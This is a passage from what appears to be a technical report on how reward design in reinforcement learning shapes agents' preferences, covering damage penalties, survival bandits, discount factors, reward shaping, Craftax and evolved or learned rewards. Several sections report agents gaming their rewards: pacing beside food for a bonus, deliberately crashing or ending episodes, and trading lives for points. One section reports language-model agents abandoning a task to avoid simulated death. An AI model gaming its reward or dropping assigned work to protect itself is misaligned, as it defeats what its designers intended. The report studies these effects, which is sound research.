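| Good, bad | −0.5 | 16% |
| Good, good, bad | 0.33 | 12.8% |

Nearly half of these foragers leave within three visits. Each calculates its average correctly but stops collecting data as soon as the average looks bad. By contrast, a forager that overestimates a patch corrects its error, because it keeps returning until its average falls.

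Luck on the first few visits can therefore make foragers with identical rewards differ in how averse they seem to thorns. Exploration reduces the problem, since three good visits after a bad first one would raise the average to 0.75 and bring the forager back. But if it explores the patch on only one choice in 20, even three good visits in a row would take about 60 choices. A network that forgot the bad visit might return much sooner, so forgetting, which is dangerous on the hill, would help here.

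*Modeling Trait Anxiety* describes two ways anxiety might increase avoidance in people. More things might come to cause fear, and avoiding them might take priority over exploring. The two would reinforce each other. A strong damage penalty could have similar effects on an artificial agent if the agent's aversion spread to places that look like where it was damaged and it then stopped visiting them.

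### Damage signals and memory

Real bodies wear out, so a robot cannot safely repeat a harmful action a thousand times to learn how much damage it does. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) simulates agents whose settings stay fixed throughout a single lifetime. Each agent detects harm to its body (nociception) through a damage signal that rises with the strain of its current work. It chooses the mix of activities that earns the most reward while keeping the total damage signal below a ceiling.

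The damage signal exists only while the agent is doing the harmful work. An agent that doesn't remember the signal goes back to the work, because it seems harmless again as soon as the agent stops, while an agent that remembers the signal continues to avoid the work.

Maass tested this on 2,000 simulated knees of floor layers, with rates of wear taken from published data.

| How the worker behaves | Age when working life ends | Career output |
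|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels damage and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Among simulated workers that felt damage and remembered it, 69.3% gained working years and none lost any. Workers that felt damage but forgot it after each day gained only about one extra year, compared with 4.4 for those that remembered it. Workers that were always cautious had the longest working lives but lower output, because they also protected knees that did not need it.

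Memory does not always help. In another simulation, the damage signal extended a care robot's certified service from 51 months to 323, but memory reduced it by 34 months. The signal gave a simulated rover little advantage over simply being cautious. Maass concludes that a damage signal is useful when a threat is hard for the individual to predict, takes little effort to avoid, and has serious consequences if ignored.

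These agents acquire lasting aversions without any change to their policy. They also work for longer without representing the end of their careers, because they store only what an activity yields and how bad it feels. A preference for a long life therefore isn't needed to explain why they protect themselves.

The damage signal can also depend on other needs. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) describes a mathematical model of a body with an energy reserve, tissue and receptors. When the model learns how strongly its receptors should respond, injuries produce stronger signals the more they harm the body. If the energy reserve can also adjust the signals, the model learns to suppress them as energy runs low. A hungry forager might therefore walk through thorns because it wants food more or because it registers the damage less.

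### When the agent has little left to lose

The threat of ruin can make an agent more cautious or less. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyse agents that start with a budget, add each reward to it and must stop when the budget reaches 0. Mathematicians call such problems survival bandits. These agents know the odds and calculate the best policy, so bad luck in training can't explain their behaviour.

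In one example, a player chooses between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal odds, so it is worth nothing on average. But a player with $1 can lose only $1. If one round remains, silver leaves that player with $2, while gold leaves $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50.

With three rounds left, a player with $1 should still start with gold, which gives an expected final budget of $6.88, against $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds left, the player should start with silver, because choosing it every time guarantees $11. Starting with gold ends the game half the time and otherwise leaves $11 and nine more rounds, for an expected final budget of about $10.

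| Budget | Rounds left | What the agent favours |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Any number | The highest average reward |
| Small | Many | The best chance of survival |
| Small | Few | The largest possible gain, however bad the loss |

The same agent with the same reward function can therefore look timid at first and reckless near the end of an episode, because how much risk it takes depends on how much reward it could still get by surviving.

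Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a heavier penalty may fail to deter an agent that is close to ruin. If the gold coin lost $1,000 instead of $10, a player with $1 would still lose only $1. They recommend rewarding an alternative that cannot lead to the bad outcome. Their conclusion about penalties assumes that the agent never loses more than its budget. The forager's energy and reward are separate, so its designer can subtract a penalty of any size before ending the episode, and training would count all of it. The model better fits a trading program whose owner has to pay the remaining debt.

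### Penalties that stop an agent from acting

When a penalty does count in full, it can be too effective. Suppose the forager may stay where it is for a reward of 0 or go on a trip for food. A trip is worth

s − tP,

where s is the chance of finding food, t is the chance of hitting thorns and P is the penalty. An untrained forager finds food on 30% of its trips and hits thorns on 40%. A skilled one finds food on 95% and hits thorns on 2%.

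| Penalty for thorns | Value of a trip, untrained | Value of a trip, skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 5 | −1.70 | 0.85 |
| 50 | −19.70 | −0.05 |

With a penalty of 5, foraging is well worth it for a skilled forager, but the untrained one earns more by staying put. If it learns to stay put before it learns to dodge thorns, it never gets the practice it needs to become skilled. This can happen with any penalty between 0.75 and 47.5.

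Animals can stop in the same way. Solomon describes a hungry rat that had learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter removed the food and electrified the alley, the rat soon stayed in the start box. Cats and dogs that received moderate shocks while eating sometimes starved themselves to death. But cats that had learned that a shock meant food was available started eating within five seconds of one. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on what comes before and after it.

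An animal may also stop trying because it has learned that its actions make no difference. Lloyd and Dayan describe dogs that were given shocks they could not escape, then moved to a second environment where they could escape but often didn't try. One proposed explanation is that the dogs expected to lack control in the new environment too, so exploring it seemed less worthwhile. The forager would face a similar problem if it first trained in a world with unavoidable thorns.

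A designer can reduce the risk by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves. Lipton and colleagues also introduced their fear penalty gradually, because this made training more stable. Solomon reports that animals get used to punishment that increases gradually, which makes it less effective. The forager doesn't adapt in this way, because a penalty of 5 lowers its reward by 5 regardless of earlier penalties.

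Penalties can also help an agent start learning. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. The standard network never scored in the time available, but the version with a fear model learned to cross, probably because the warnings about cars gave it something to learn from before it first scored.

Giving the agent another way to reach its goal can make even a mild penalty effective. In an experiment that Solomon describes, animals learned one route to food and were then punished for using it. When the experimenters opened a new route, the animals never went back to the old one. But the effect can be dangerously strong. In preliminary observations at Solomon's laboratory, experimenters rewarded puppies for eating pellets and hit them with a newspaper for eating horsemeat. The puppies starved when horsemeat was the only food available.

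### From avoiding damage to valuing survival

The puppies avoided a mild punishment and died as a result. Avoiding a particular harm is therefore different from wanting to survive, even in animals that evolution has shaped for survival.

An experimenter could test which of these a forager has learned by adding an exit that ends the run without causing damage. The forager would first have to learn what the exit does, without being rewarded or penalized for using it. The table covers each possible motive in isolation.

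| What the forager cares about | Thorns that have become harmless | Exit while food remains | Exit when no food remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping away from anything that looks like thorns | Avoids them | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Avoiding damage | Crosses them | Takes it if more damage is likely | Takes it if more damage is likely |
| Getting food | Crosses them | Avoids it | Indifferent |
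| Staying alive for its own sake | Crosses them | Avoids it | Avoids it |

Only the last column distinguishes a forager that values survival itself from one that needs to survive in order to eat. A forager that aimed only to avoid damage might even take the exit, because it can't be damaged after the run ends.

A general preference for survival might still develop from training on many different hazards. If thorns, fire and deep water look nothing alike, an agent could learn what they have in common instead of learning about each one separately. In Brown and Young's simple model of the maze agents, shared features gain the most value, which suggests that the agent would learn most about the features these hazards share.

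Suppose there are ten hazards that look different from one another, each with a penalty of 1. All ten cause damage, and two can also end the run. If all values start at 0 and every feature is equally easy to learn, training gives damage a value of −0.90 and ending the run a value of only −0.07. The agent would strongly avoid a new hazard that it expected to cause damage, but would barely avoid one that it expected to end the run without damage. This is because every hazard that could end the run in training also caused damage, so the aversion to damage already accounted for most of the penalty.

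This calculation leaves out the food that a dead forager can no longer eat. Losing that food gives an agent that plans ahead a reason to stay alive, but only while there is food left to eat. To train a more general aversion to ending the run, a designer would have to include endings that cause no damage and penalise those too.

Penalizing an agent for dying does not always make it die less often. Lipton and colleagues treated every lost life in three Atari games as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear model led to fewer deaths and higher scores. In Seaquest, a submarine game, scores rose but the agent died about as often as before. They suggest that it may have been trading lives for points. As with the shields in Monster Gridworld, the penalty used in training is not a reliable guide to the agent's goal.

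Language models can act as if they want to survive without any training on a survival reward. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) placed them in a simulated world where agents gather energy and die when it runs out. When told to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, many agents abandoned the task. They may have picked up this caution from human writing, or treated the simulation as a game in which dying means losing. Self-protective behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a survival reward produced it.

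Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models from 2024 and 2025, with a budget of $1 and instructions to maximise expected returns. With ten rounds to play, all five chose the silver coin. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose gold, which carried an even chance of elimination, when they could reason without a limit. When told to reason as little as possible, they chose silver, as did the two models without extended reasoning. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The instructions also set the goal, so the choices show how well the models calculated, not whether they had a preference for staying in the game.

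Balduzzi argues that language models are not self-sustaining because they do nothing to avoid or repair damage to their weights, even though such damage can impair them. In both the coin game and the poison zone, an agent's "death" left the model's weights untouched.

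## How the design of the reward changes what the agent prefers

A designer who wants the forager to hurry might charge it 0.1 for every step. With a discount factor of g = 0.95, paying that cost forever adds up to

0.1(1 + g + g² + …) = 0.1/(1 − g) = 2,

so an endless life without food is worth −2. If dying costs the forager 1, it does better to die. If dying costs 5, it does better to live.

The result is the same if the forager is going to die later anyway. Living for n more steps and then dying with a penalty of P is worth −2(1 − gⁿ) − gⁿP. This is better than dying immediately, which is worth −P, whenever P is above 2, for any n. The forager should therefore die as soon as it can if the penalty is 1, and delay death as long as it can if the penalty is 5.

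The threshold depends on the discount factor, g. At g = 0.99, the endless penalty adds up to 10, so even a forager that loses 5 by dying does better by dying. A designer who raised g to make the forager more far-sighted could reverse its choice without changing any reward.

A gain of 0.1 per step has the opposite effect. At g = 0.95 it makes endless life worth +2, which gives the forager a reason to avoid anything that ends the episode, possibly including food. If eating a berry gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the forager does best to collect 0.1 at every step until its energy has almost run out, and only then eat.

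Trained agents do sometimes use death in this way. In *EVAAA*, agents ended their own episodes when they could not find food. A student thesis, *Designing and implementing a survival agent using reinforcement learning in Unity*, reports that small mistakes in the reward could make an agent freeze or crash on purpose. A reward that penalized living more than dying would explain the crashes, as a heavy penalty for failed attempts would the freezing.

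Time limits also affect how much the agent values survival. Suppose the forager earns 0.1 per step, can observe the time, and trains in episodes that stop after 200 steps. If the training code treats the stop as a death, staying alive is worth 2 at the start but only 0.45 with five steps left, so the forager has less reason to be careful as the end approaches. If the code treats the stop as a pause and adds the agent's own estimate of the reward that would have followed, staying alive is worth 2 throughout.

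### How far ahead the reward reaches

Suppose the forager can cross thorns now, for a penalty of 0.5, to reach food worth 1 after k steps. Crossing is worth −0.5 + gᵏ, so it is worthwhile as long as gᵏ is above 0.5.

| Discount factor | Longest wait worth a penalty of 0.5 | Longest wait worth a penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 21 steps |
| 0.95 | 13 steps | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 229 steps |
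| 0.999 | 692 steps | 2,301 steps |

Reducing the thorn penalty to a fifth of its size slightly more than triples the longest wait that is worthwhile for the agent. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that wait about ten times as long.

Distant dangers count for less in the same way. A penalty of 5 for dying 50 steps from now counts for 3.0 now at g = 0.99, but only 0.03 at g = 0.9. The forager with g = 0.9 would risk that death for almost any meal, although it would avoid the same death if it were one step away.

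### Fixed payments and set points

With a fixed reward of 1 per meal, the hundredth berry is worth as much as the first, so a forager that can always reach another does best to keep eating. Under the set-point reward, meals give less reward as the forager nears its set point and negative reward once it is there, so it does best to stop eating until it has used some energy.

The two rewards also differ in how much reason they give the forager to stay alive. With g = 0.9 and a berry at every step, the fixed reward makes the future worth 10, and the forager loses all of it if the episode ends. Under the drive-based reward, a forager already at its set point can gain nothing more overall, so its best possible future is worth 0, the same as death without a penalty. Any later shortfall makes living worth slightly less. A designer who wants an agent that stops when it has enough may therefore get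 one with no reason to stay alive, unless it also receives a separate reward for being alive.

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) tested agents on unlimited and homeostatic rewards in a walled 5-by-5 grid. In the simplest task, they earned unlimited points for eating. In the homeostasis task, they also lost points whenever their food level was too low or too high. In another task, food regrew more slowly when little was left and not at all once it was gone.

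Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, DQN (a deep Q-network), PPO and A2C (an actor-critic method), for about a million steps each. He repeated the training 100 times, with three network designs for each algorithm. He also tested a set of handwritten rules and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, which he ran only once per task. The table gives average scores, using the best of the three designs for each algorithm.

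| Task | Random moves | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with tiles that injure | −1.15 | 19.81 | 10.06 | −0.83 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food that regrows | 9.04 | 1.91 | 4.67 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

On the homeostasis task, no learner did noticeably better than random moves. DQN and the language model had found food easily in the first task, so they didn't fail because they couldn't find it. The averages don't show whether they ate too much or too little. When Pihlakas trained and tested the agents on the same layout, the best DQN agent's score improved to −72.91, still far below that of the handwritten rules.

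A set point in the reward therefore does not guarantee that an agent will stop when it has enough. Yoshida's four-legged animals learned to regulate two nutrients, so reinforcement learning can produce such an agent, but these common algorithms did not produce one in a million steps.

An agent that moved at random did best when food regrew. It takes a while to find its first meal, and by then food has spread across the map. The trained agents and those following handwritten rules ate too soon. Whether waiting is better depends on how much the agent discounts future rewards, as well as on the reward per meal. If an agent can eat one berry now for a reward of 1, or wait ten steps and eat two, waiting is worth 2g¹⁰, where g is the discount factor. This is 0.70 at g = 0.9, so eating now is better, but 1.81 at g = 0.99, so waiting is better.

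### Rewards along the way

On a large grid, the forager might wander for thousands of steps before its first meal, with no reward to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called shaping. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such rewards speed up learning by focusing exploration on a critical part of the environment.

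Added rewards can also change the best goal for the agent to pursue. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give two examples. A robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball may collect that reward over and over instead of scoring goals. A cyclist rewarded for keeping its balance may ride in circles if turning towards its destination is risky.

The forager can fall into the same trap. Suppose it gets a bonus of 0.2 whenever it enters the square beside a berry bush, and eating pays 1 and ends the episode. With g = 0.95, a forager on that square can eat for 1, or step out and back in forever for

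0.2g/(1 − g²) = 1.95.

The agent earns more reward by pacing up and down beside the food. The bonus makes pacing the best policy, so this behavior is not a learning error.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the square beside the bush has a potential of 0.2 and the square outside has 0, stepping in pays 0.19 and stepping out costs 0.2. The cost comes one step later, so it counts for 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and a round trip earns exactly nothing.

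The same cancellation happens on any path. Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φ₁ for the potential after one step, and so on. The added rewards sum to

(gΦ₁ − Φ₀) + g(gΦ₂ − Φ₁) + g²(gΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

As with the drives in the homeostatic forager's total, the later terms cancel, so the total added reward depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced some well-known failures of shaping to added rewards that lacked this form. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates the theorem to say that only added rewards of this form preserve the best policies under all possible rules of the environment. It also shows that this holds even when the designer knows certain things about those rules.

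If an episode ends after T steps, shaping leaves over a term gᵀΦ(end), which disappears only if the final state has a potential of 0. Suppose the designer sets the potential to minus the forager's damage. A forager that dies with a damage of 2 must then receive a reward of 2 at the moment of death, to cancel the earlier shaping penalties. Without this reward, shaping would add a net penalty for dying injured. A designer might well delete it, however, because it looks like a reward for dying.

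### What shaping can change in a real learner

Real agents seldom learn the best policy exactly, so their preferences also depend on how they learn. Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial action values include the potential. For such agents, shaping acts as an initial estimate of each state's value. Enough experience corrects errors in this estimate, but an agent that stops visiting a state early can keep them.

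In the simplest policy-gradient method, shaping has even less effect. When the forager chooses at a fork, shaping lowers the total reward that follows by Φ(fork), whichever way it goes. If left leads to a total of G₁ and right to G₂, the average change in its weight is

ap(1 − p)[(G₁ − Φ) − (G₂ − Φ)] = ap(1 − p)(G₁ − G₂),

as it was without shaping.

Many practical methods, including PPO as designers usually run it, use learned values to estimate part of the total reward instead of waiting to observe all of it. Early in training those values are wrong, so rewards that arrive soon have more influence. Suppose the designer attaches the potential to red leaves because they grow beside berries. A new actor-critic forager whose learned values are all 0 gets a positive prediction error the first time it reaches the leaves. It then becomes more likely to approach them, even if it has not yet eaten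 anything.

This head start could decide which proxy goal the agent acquires. In Brown and Young's equal-weight model, training splits the remaining value equally between the leaves and the berries. If the forager learns about both together from the start, each ends with half of the value. If shaping has already given the leaves 0.5, the leaves end with 0.75 and the berries with 0.25. Both foragers behave perfectly in training, where leaves and berries always appear together, but the shaped forager will favour the leaves if the two later appear separately. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only which policy is best under the training conditions.

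The theorem also doesn't apply to most working robots. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct bonuses that don't preserve the best policy. In these robots, a preference for the bonus could be optimal under the reward they were trained on.

### Craftax

Craftax, a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built for reinforcement learning research, combines all these choices. The player has to eat, drink, sleep, make tools and fight on nine floors, from a grassy overworld down to a final boss. An episode can last 100,000 steps. Most of the reward comes from achievements, each rewarded only once per episode.

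| Category | Reward for each | Number | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 25 | 25 | Collect wood, eat a cow, defeat a zombie |
| Intermediate | 3 | 18 | 54 | Enter the dungeon, make iron armour |
| Advanced | 5 | 15 | 75 | Enter the vault, learn the fireball spell |
| Very advanced | 8 | 9 | 72 | Enter the fire realm, defeat the necromancer |

The total is 226. The agent also loses 0.1 for each point of health it loses and gains 0.1 for each point it recovers.

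The health reward is almost potential-based. With a potential of 0.1 times health, the reward for each step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals

[gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − g)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is pure shaping, and its final potential is 0 because health is 0 at death, so only the last term can affect which policy is best. At Matthews and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, that term gives a reward of 0.001 per step for each point of health. An endless life with 10 points of health would yield a discounted total of 1, the same as collecting wood once. The reward therefore favors being alive and healthy only very slightly. An agent in Craftax has reason to survive mainly because it has achievements left to earn.

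Distant achievements also count for little. At g = 0.99, an achievement worth 8 outweighs the permanent loss of one health point only if it is at most 436 steps away. Matthews and colleagues tried discount factors up to 0.9995 when tuning PPO and settled on 0.99, so a longer horizon does not necessarily help a learner.

In early experiments, researchers gave agents a reward of 1 for every achievement. Agents usually died quickly in the dungeon and learned to stay out. The researchers then raised the rewards for harder achievements to encourage exploration. Suppose an agent expects to earn another 4 in the overworld, and entering the dungeon gives it an even chance of dying before it earns any of that. Entering then reduces its expected future reward by 2. If the reward for entering is 1, the agent should stay out, and if it is 3, the agent should go in. An observer might call an agent that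 enters braver than one that stays out, although both face the same danger and have the same amount to lose.

The new rewards had side effects. As agents with a memory got better at reaching the dungeon, they defeated zombies less often, because zombies live only in the overworld and defeating one earns a reward of just 1. The agents also ignored the difficult task of growing and eating a plant.

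Progress was slow at first. Ten times as much training barely improved the best agent of 2024, and *CODE-SHARP*, a February 2026 paper on discovering new skills, reported that trained algorithms had reached only the first four levels. In September, Cornelisse described an agent that reached the fire realm on dungeon level 6 and earned a reward of 162, or 71% of the maximum, in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (2026). She trained it from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps, using a 14-million-parameter network with memory. An untrained network entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of 1,000 episodes and never reached 53 of the 67 achievements.

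Cornelisse points out that gathering materials for armour exposes the agent to monsters now but protects it later. Her agent does make armour, but this doesn't show that it cares about its future safety, because it gets a reward of 3 for making iron armour and could be doing so for that reward alone, or out of habit. Eating is a better test because only the first cow gives a reward, of 1. An agent that keeps eating cows must have some other reason, such as staying alive, or a habit of eating when hungry left over from training. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations with a devaluation test, by making cows poisonous.

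### Which designs favour stable preferences

A preference is more likely to be stable if it is far from a threshold. With g = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, a forager that loses 5 by dying should still prefer life if the penalty doubles to 0.2. A forager that loses 2.1 by dying should switch to preferring death if the penalty rises to 0.11. Both behave the same way in training, so the designer would not notice the difference until something changed.

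Rewards that apply in many situations should also help make preferences persistent. A set point gives the agent a fixed ranking of its bodily states, but its ranking of foods still changes from meal to meal. An experimenter should therefore look for stability in the energy level the agent maintains. Rewards given only the first time an outcome occurs give the agent less reason to keep valuing that outcome. Bonuses that aren't potential-based can produce a strong preference for something the designer didn't intend, and that preference may be just as stable as an intended one.

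Some of these claims are better supported than others. The thresholds and the shaping theorem are mathematically certain, but they describe the best policy, which a trained agent may not follow. Experiments in Craftax have shown that changing rewards alters behaviour, and Pihlakas's tests have shown that agents may fail to learn a bounded reward at all. Experiments with coins and mazes have tested the effects of varied training and of the order of goals. The claims about how the discount factor, the set point and shaping affect how long a preference lasts are still predictions. To test them, an experimenter could train copies of one forager that differ in a single design choice, stop rewarding all of them for berries while learning continues, and compare how long each copy keeps choosing berries over an unrewarded food.

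## When the reward itself is learned or evolved

So far in this report, a person has chosen the forager's reward. Evolution shaped the rewards of rats and human beings by favouring animals whose pleasures and pains led them to survive and reproduce. A designer can imitate this process by letting an automated search or a second learner produce the reward.

When the reward is itself learned or evolved, training has two levels. Suppose a designer wants foragers that eat as many meals as possible over their lifetimes. An outer process tries many reward functions. For each one, it trains new foragers in a range of grids and counts the meals they eat, then it keeps the function whose foragers ate the most. At the inner level, each forager learns only from the reward it receives and has no access to the meal count.

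Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the outer score "fitness". They define the optimal reward for a given learner as the one that produces the highest expected fitness across the environments it might live in. For many learners, some other reward works better than a reward for fitness itself, such as 1 per meal.

### Evaluations that agents inherit

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early two-level system in 1991. Their simulated agents lived among plants they could eat, carnivores, walls, and trees where they could hide. Each agent had an action network that chose its moves and an evaluation network that scored its situation. It inherited the evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, and the starting weights of the action network, which then changed through learning. The reward at each step was the change in the score:

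r = E(now) − E(one step earlier).

Agents that inherited a high score for being near plants would learn to approach them and so tend to leave more offspring. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that any such innate evaluation, including pain at damage, must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent and stopped each trial after 2,000 steps.

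| Agents | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed weights | 905 |
| Random moves | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Inheritance added only 60 steps to what populations achieved with learning alone. Changing the form of the controller made a bigger difference. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules, populations lasted 1,277 steps with evolution and 1,149 without it. But evolution has little time to work in 2,000 steps, and Ackley and Littman had run some of their populations for more than 3 million.

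In those long runs, some behaviour that agents had first learned, such as approaching plants, gradually became innate. Ackley and Littman also saw a shielding effect. Once agents inherited good behaviour, a bad evaluation network did them little harm, so selection no longer removed it. An agent's inherited evaluations can therefore be a poor guide to what it does and to what helps it survive.

### Why a hungry agent needs a reward for drinking

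In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these corners vary from one life to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

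The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. This one produced the most meals:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the upper row matters most. It includes a penalty of 0.04 for each step the agent is thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best hunger-only function included such a penalty.

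Suppose only meals bring reward, and an agent has just taken its first drink at least five steps from the food. Even if it walked straight there, it would arrive before its thirst returned at most 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An agent that has just begun learning wanders, so its chance is lower. After its first meal, it still needs several more successful trips before any of the meal's value spreads back to the water.

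With the thirst penalty, the drink pays off immediately, because it saves 0.04 on every step until thirst returns. At the agent's discount factor of 0.99, the expected saving is

0.04(1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + …) = 0.04/(1 − 0.891) = 0.37,

where 0.891 is 0.99 × 0.9. The agent can therefore learn to drink before it has learned that drinking lets it eat.

A much larger penalty would reduce fitness. An agent that becomes thirsty beside the food has to walk at least five steps back to the water. Over five steps, a penalty of 0.04 per step adds up to 0.2, less than the agent gains from one meal. A penalty of 0.4 per step adds up to 2, so the agent would need about four meals per trip to make leaving the water worthwhile. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too little.

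The agent needs a separate reward for drinking only because its ability to learn is limited. In a 2010 follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out that rewarding meals alone would be enough for an agent with a suitable algorithm, a stable world and unlimited time to learn. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a person who fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by caring only about descendants, but that it helps everyone else to value eating and sex as well.

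An agent that plans still needs such rewards if its model is wrong. In the 2010 paper, a simulated bird searches three corridors for a worm that stays hidden until the bird reaches it. Each time the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans with a model that ignores where it has already looked, so it keeps expecting food in places where it once ate.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
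|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| For eating and for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The best reward gave a weight of 0.99 to actions the bird had not taken recently and only 0.15 to eating. Potential-based shaping would have left the bird's faulty plan unchanged. Someone who knew only that the outer process had selected for eating would have badly misjudged what this bird's reward encouraged.

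### Priorities and rewards that change

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, put both levels inside one agent. They first train an inner controller to pursue achievement, energy and safety in any proportion, and then freeze it. An outer network, trained only on a high-level goal such as long-term survival, sets the weight of each objective based on the agent's state.

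Suppose there are only two objectives, energy and achievement. Going to a charger has a value of 0.8 for energy and 0.1 for achievement, while picking fruit has values of 0.1 and 0.9. If the outer network weights energy at 0.7 and achievement at 0.3, the charger scores 0.59 and the fruit 0.34. If it swaps the weights, the charger scores 0.31 and the fruit 0.66.

The trained network shifted between objectives as conditions changed, and it did better on the survival task than any fixed weighting that Liu and colleagues tested. They call these shifting weights emotional preferences only because of their function, and do not suggest that the agent feels anything. An agent like this can reverse its choice between fruit and a charger without learning anything new. The rule that links its state to its priorities stays stable, so an experimenter has to compare choices made in the same state.

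The outer network can select only among behaviours the inner controller already has. If the controller has never learned to escape from a predator, no set of weights will make it escape.

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) describes simulated creatures whose rewards change from one generation to the next. The creatures eat, reproduce and collect useless coins. They start with a reward of 0.3 for each coin, the same as for a unit of food. Bailey steadily increases the supply of coins until the creatures spend so much time collecting them that they starve or fail to reproduce.

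Each mother compares the reward she has received from each source with an inherited expectation for her age. If she got more than expected from coins, her offspring receive a slightly higher reward for coins, and if she got less, a slightly lower one. The average reward for coins can fall even as coins become plentiful, because heavy collectors have fewer offspring. If half the mothers collect more than expected and have one offspring each, while the other half collect less and have two, the average falls by a third of the adjustment each generation.

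| What could change | Populations that survived a slow rise in coins | Populations that survived a fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Genes | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour and genes | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour and rewards | 80% | 83% |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 75% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 10 or 12 runs. Learning alone delayed extinction but did not prevent it, because the creatures kept learning to pursue the same reward. Dying early carried a penalty of 1, so collecting fewer coins could have earned them more reward overall, but they died out before learning this. Where rewards could change and the population survived, the reward for a coin fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

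When Bailey made the coins nutritious, the reward for collecting them rose to its maximum of 1, and the reward for eating ordinary food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. When the coins were strongly poisonous, all 12 populations died even though their rewards could change. All the creatures in a population share one learned policy, so the experiment shows only how a population, rather than an individual, can lose a preference.

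### When people reward the means

Developers often train a reward function on human choices. In a common method, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward function that explains which clips they chose. Suppose one clip ends with the forager beside a berry bush and the other ends with it on bare ground. People will probably choose the first because they expect the forager to eat soon. The program fits the reward as if they had judged only what the clip shows, so it attaches reward to standing beside the bush.

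Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this can do with an example that has only three situations. Here it is with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple:

| Situation | True reward per step | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | The agent reaches the means after 98 steps on average, if it tries |
| The means | −1 | The agent stays, or moves on to the end |
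| The end | 100 | The agent goes back to waiting |

A full cycle takes 98 + 1 + 1 = 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a cycle earns 105, or 1.05 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the means forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

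Any learned reward above about 1.01 for the means has this effect, although the end pays 100. Marklund and colleagues measure the error by supposing that the learned reward is

(1 − b)r + bV,

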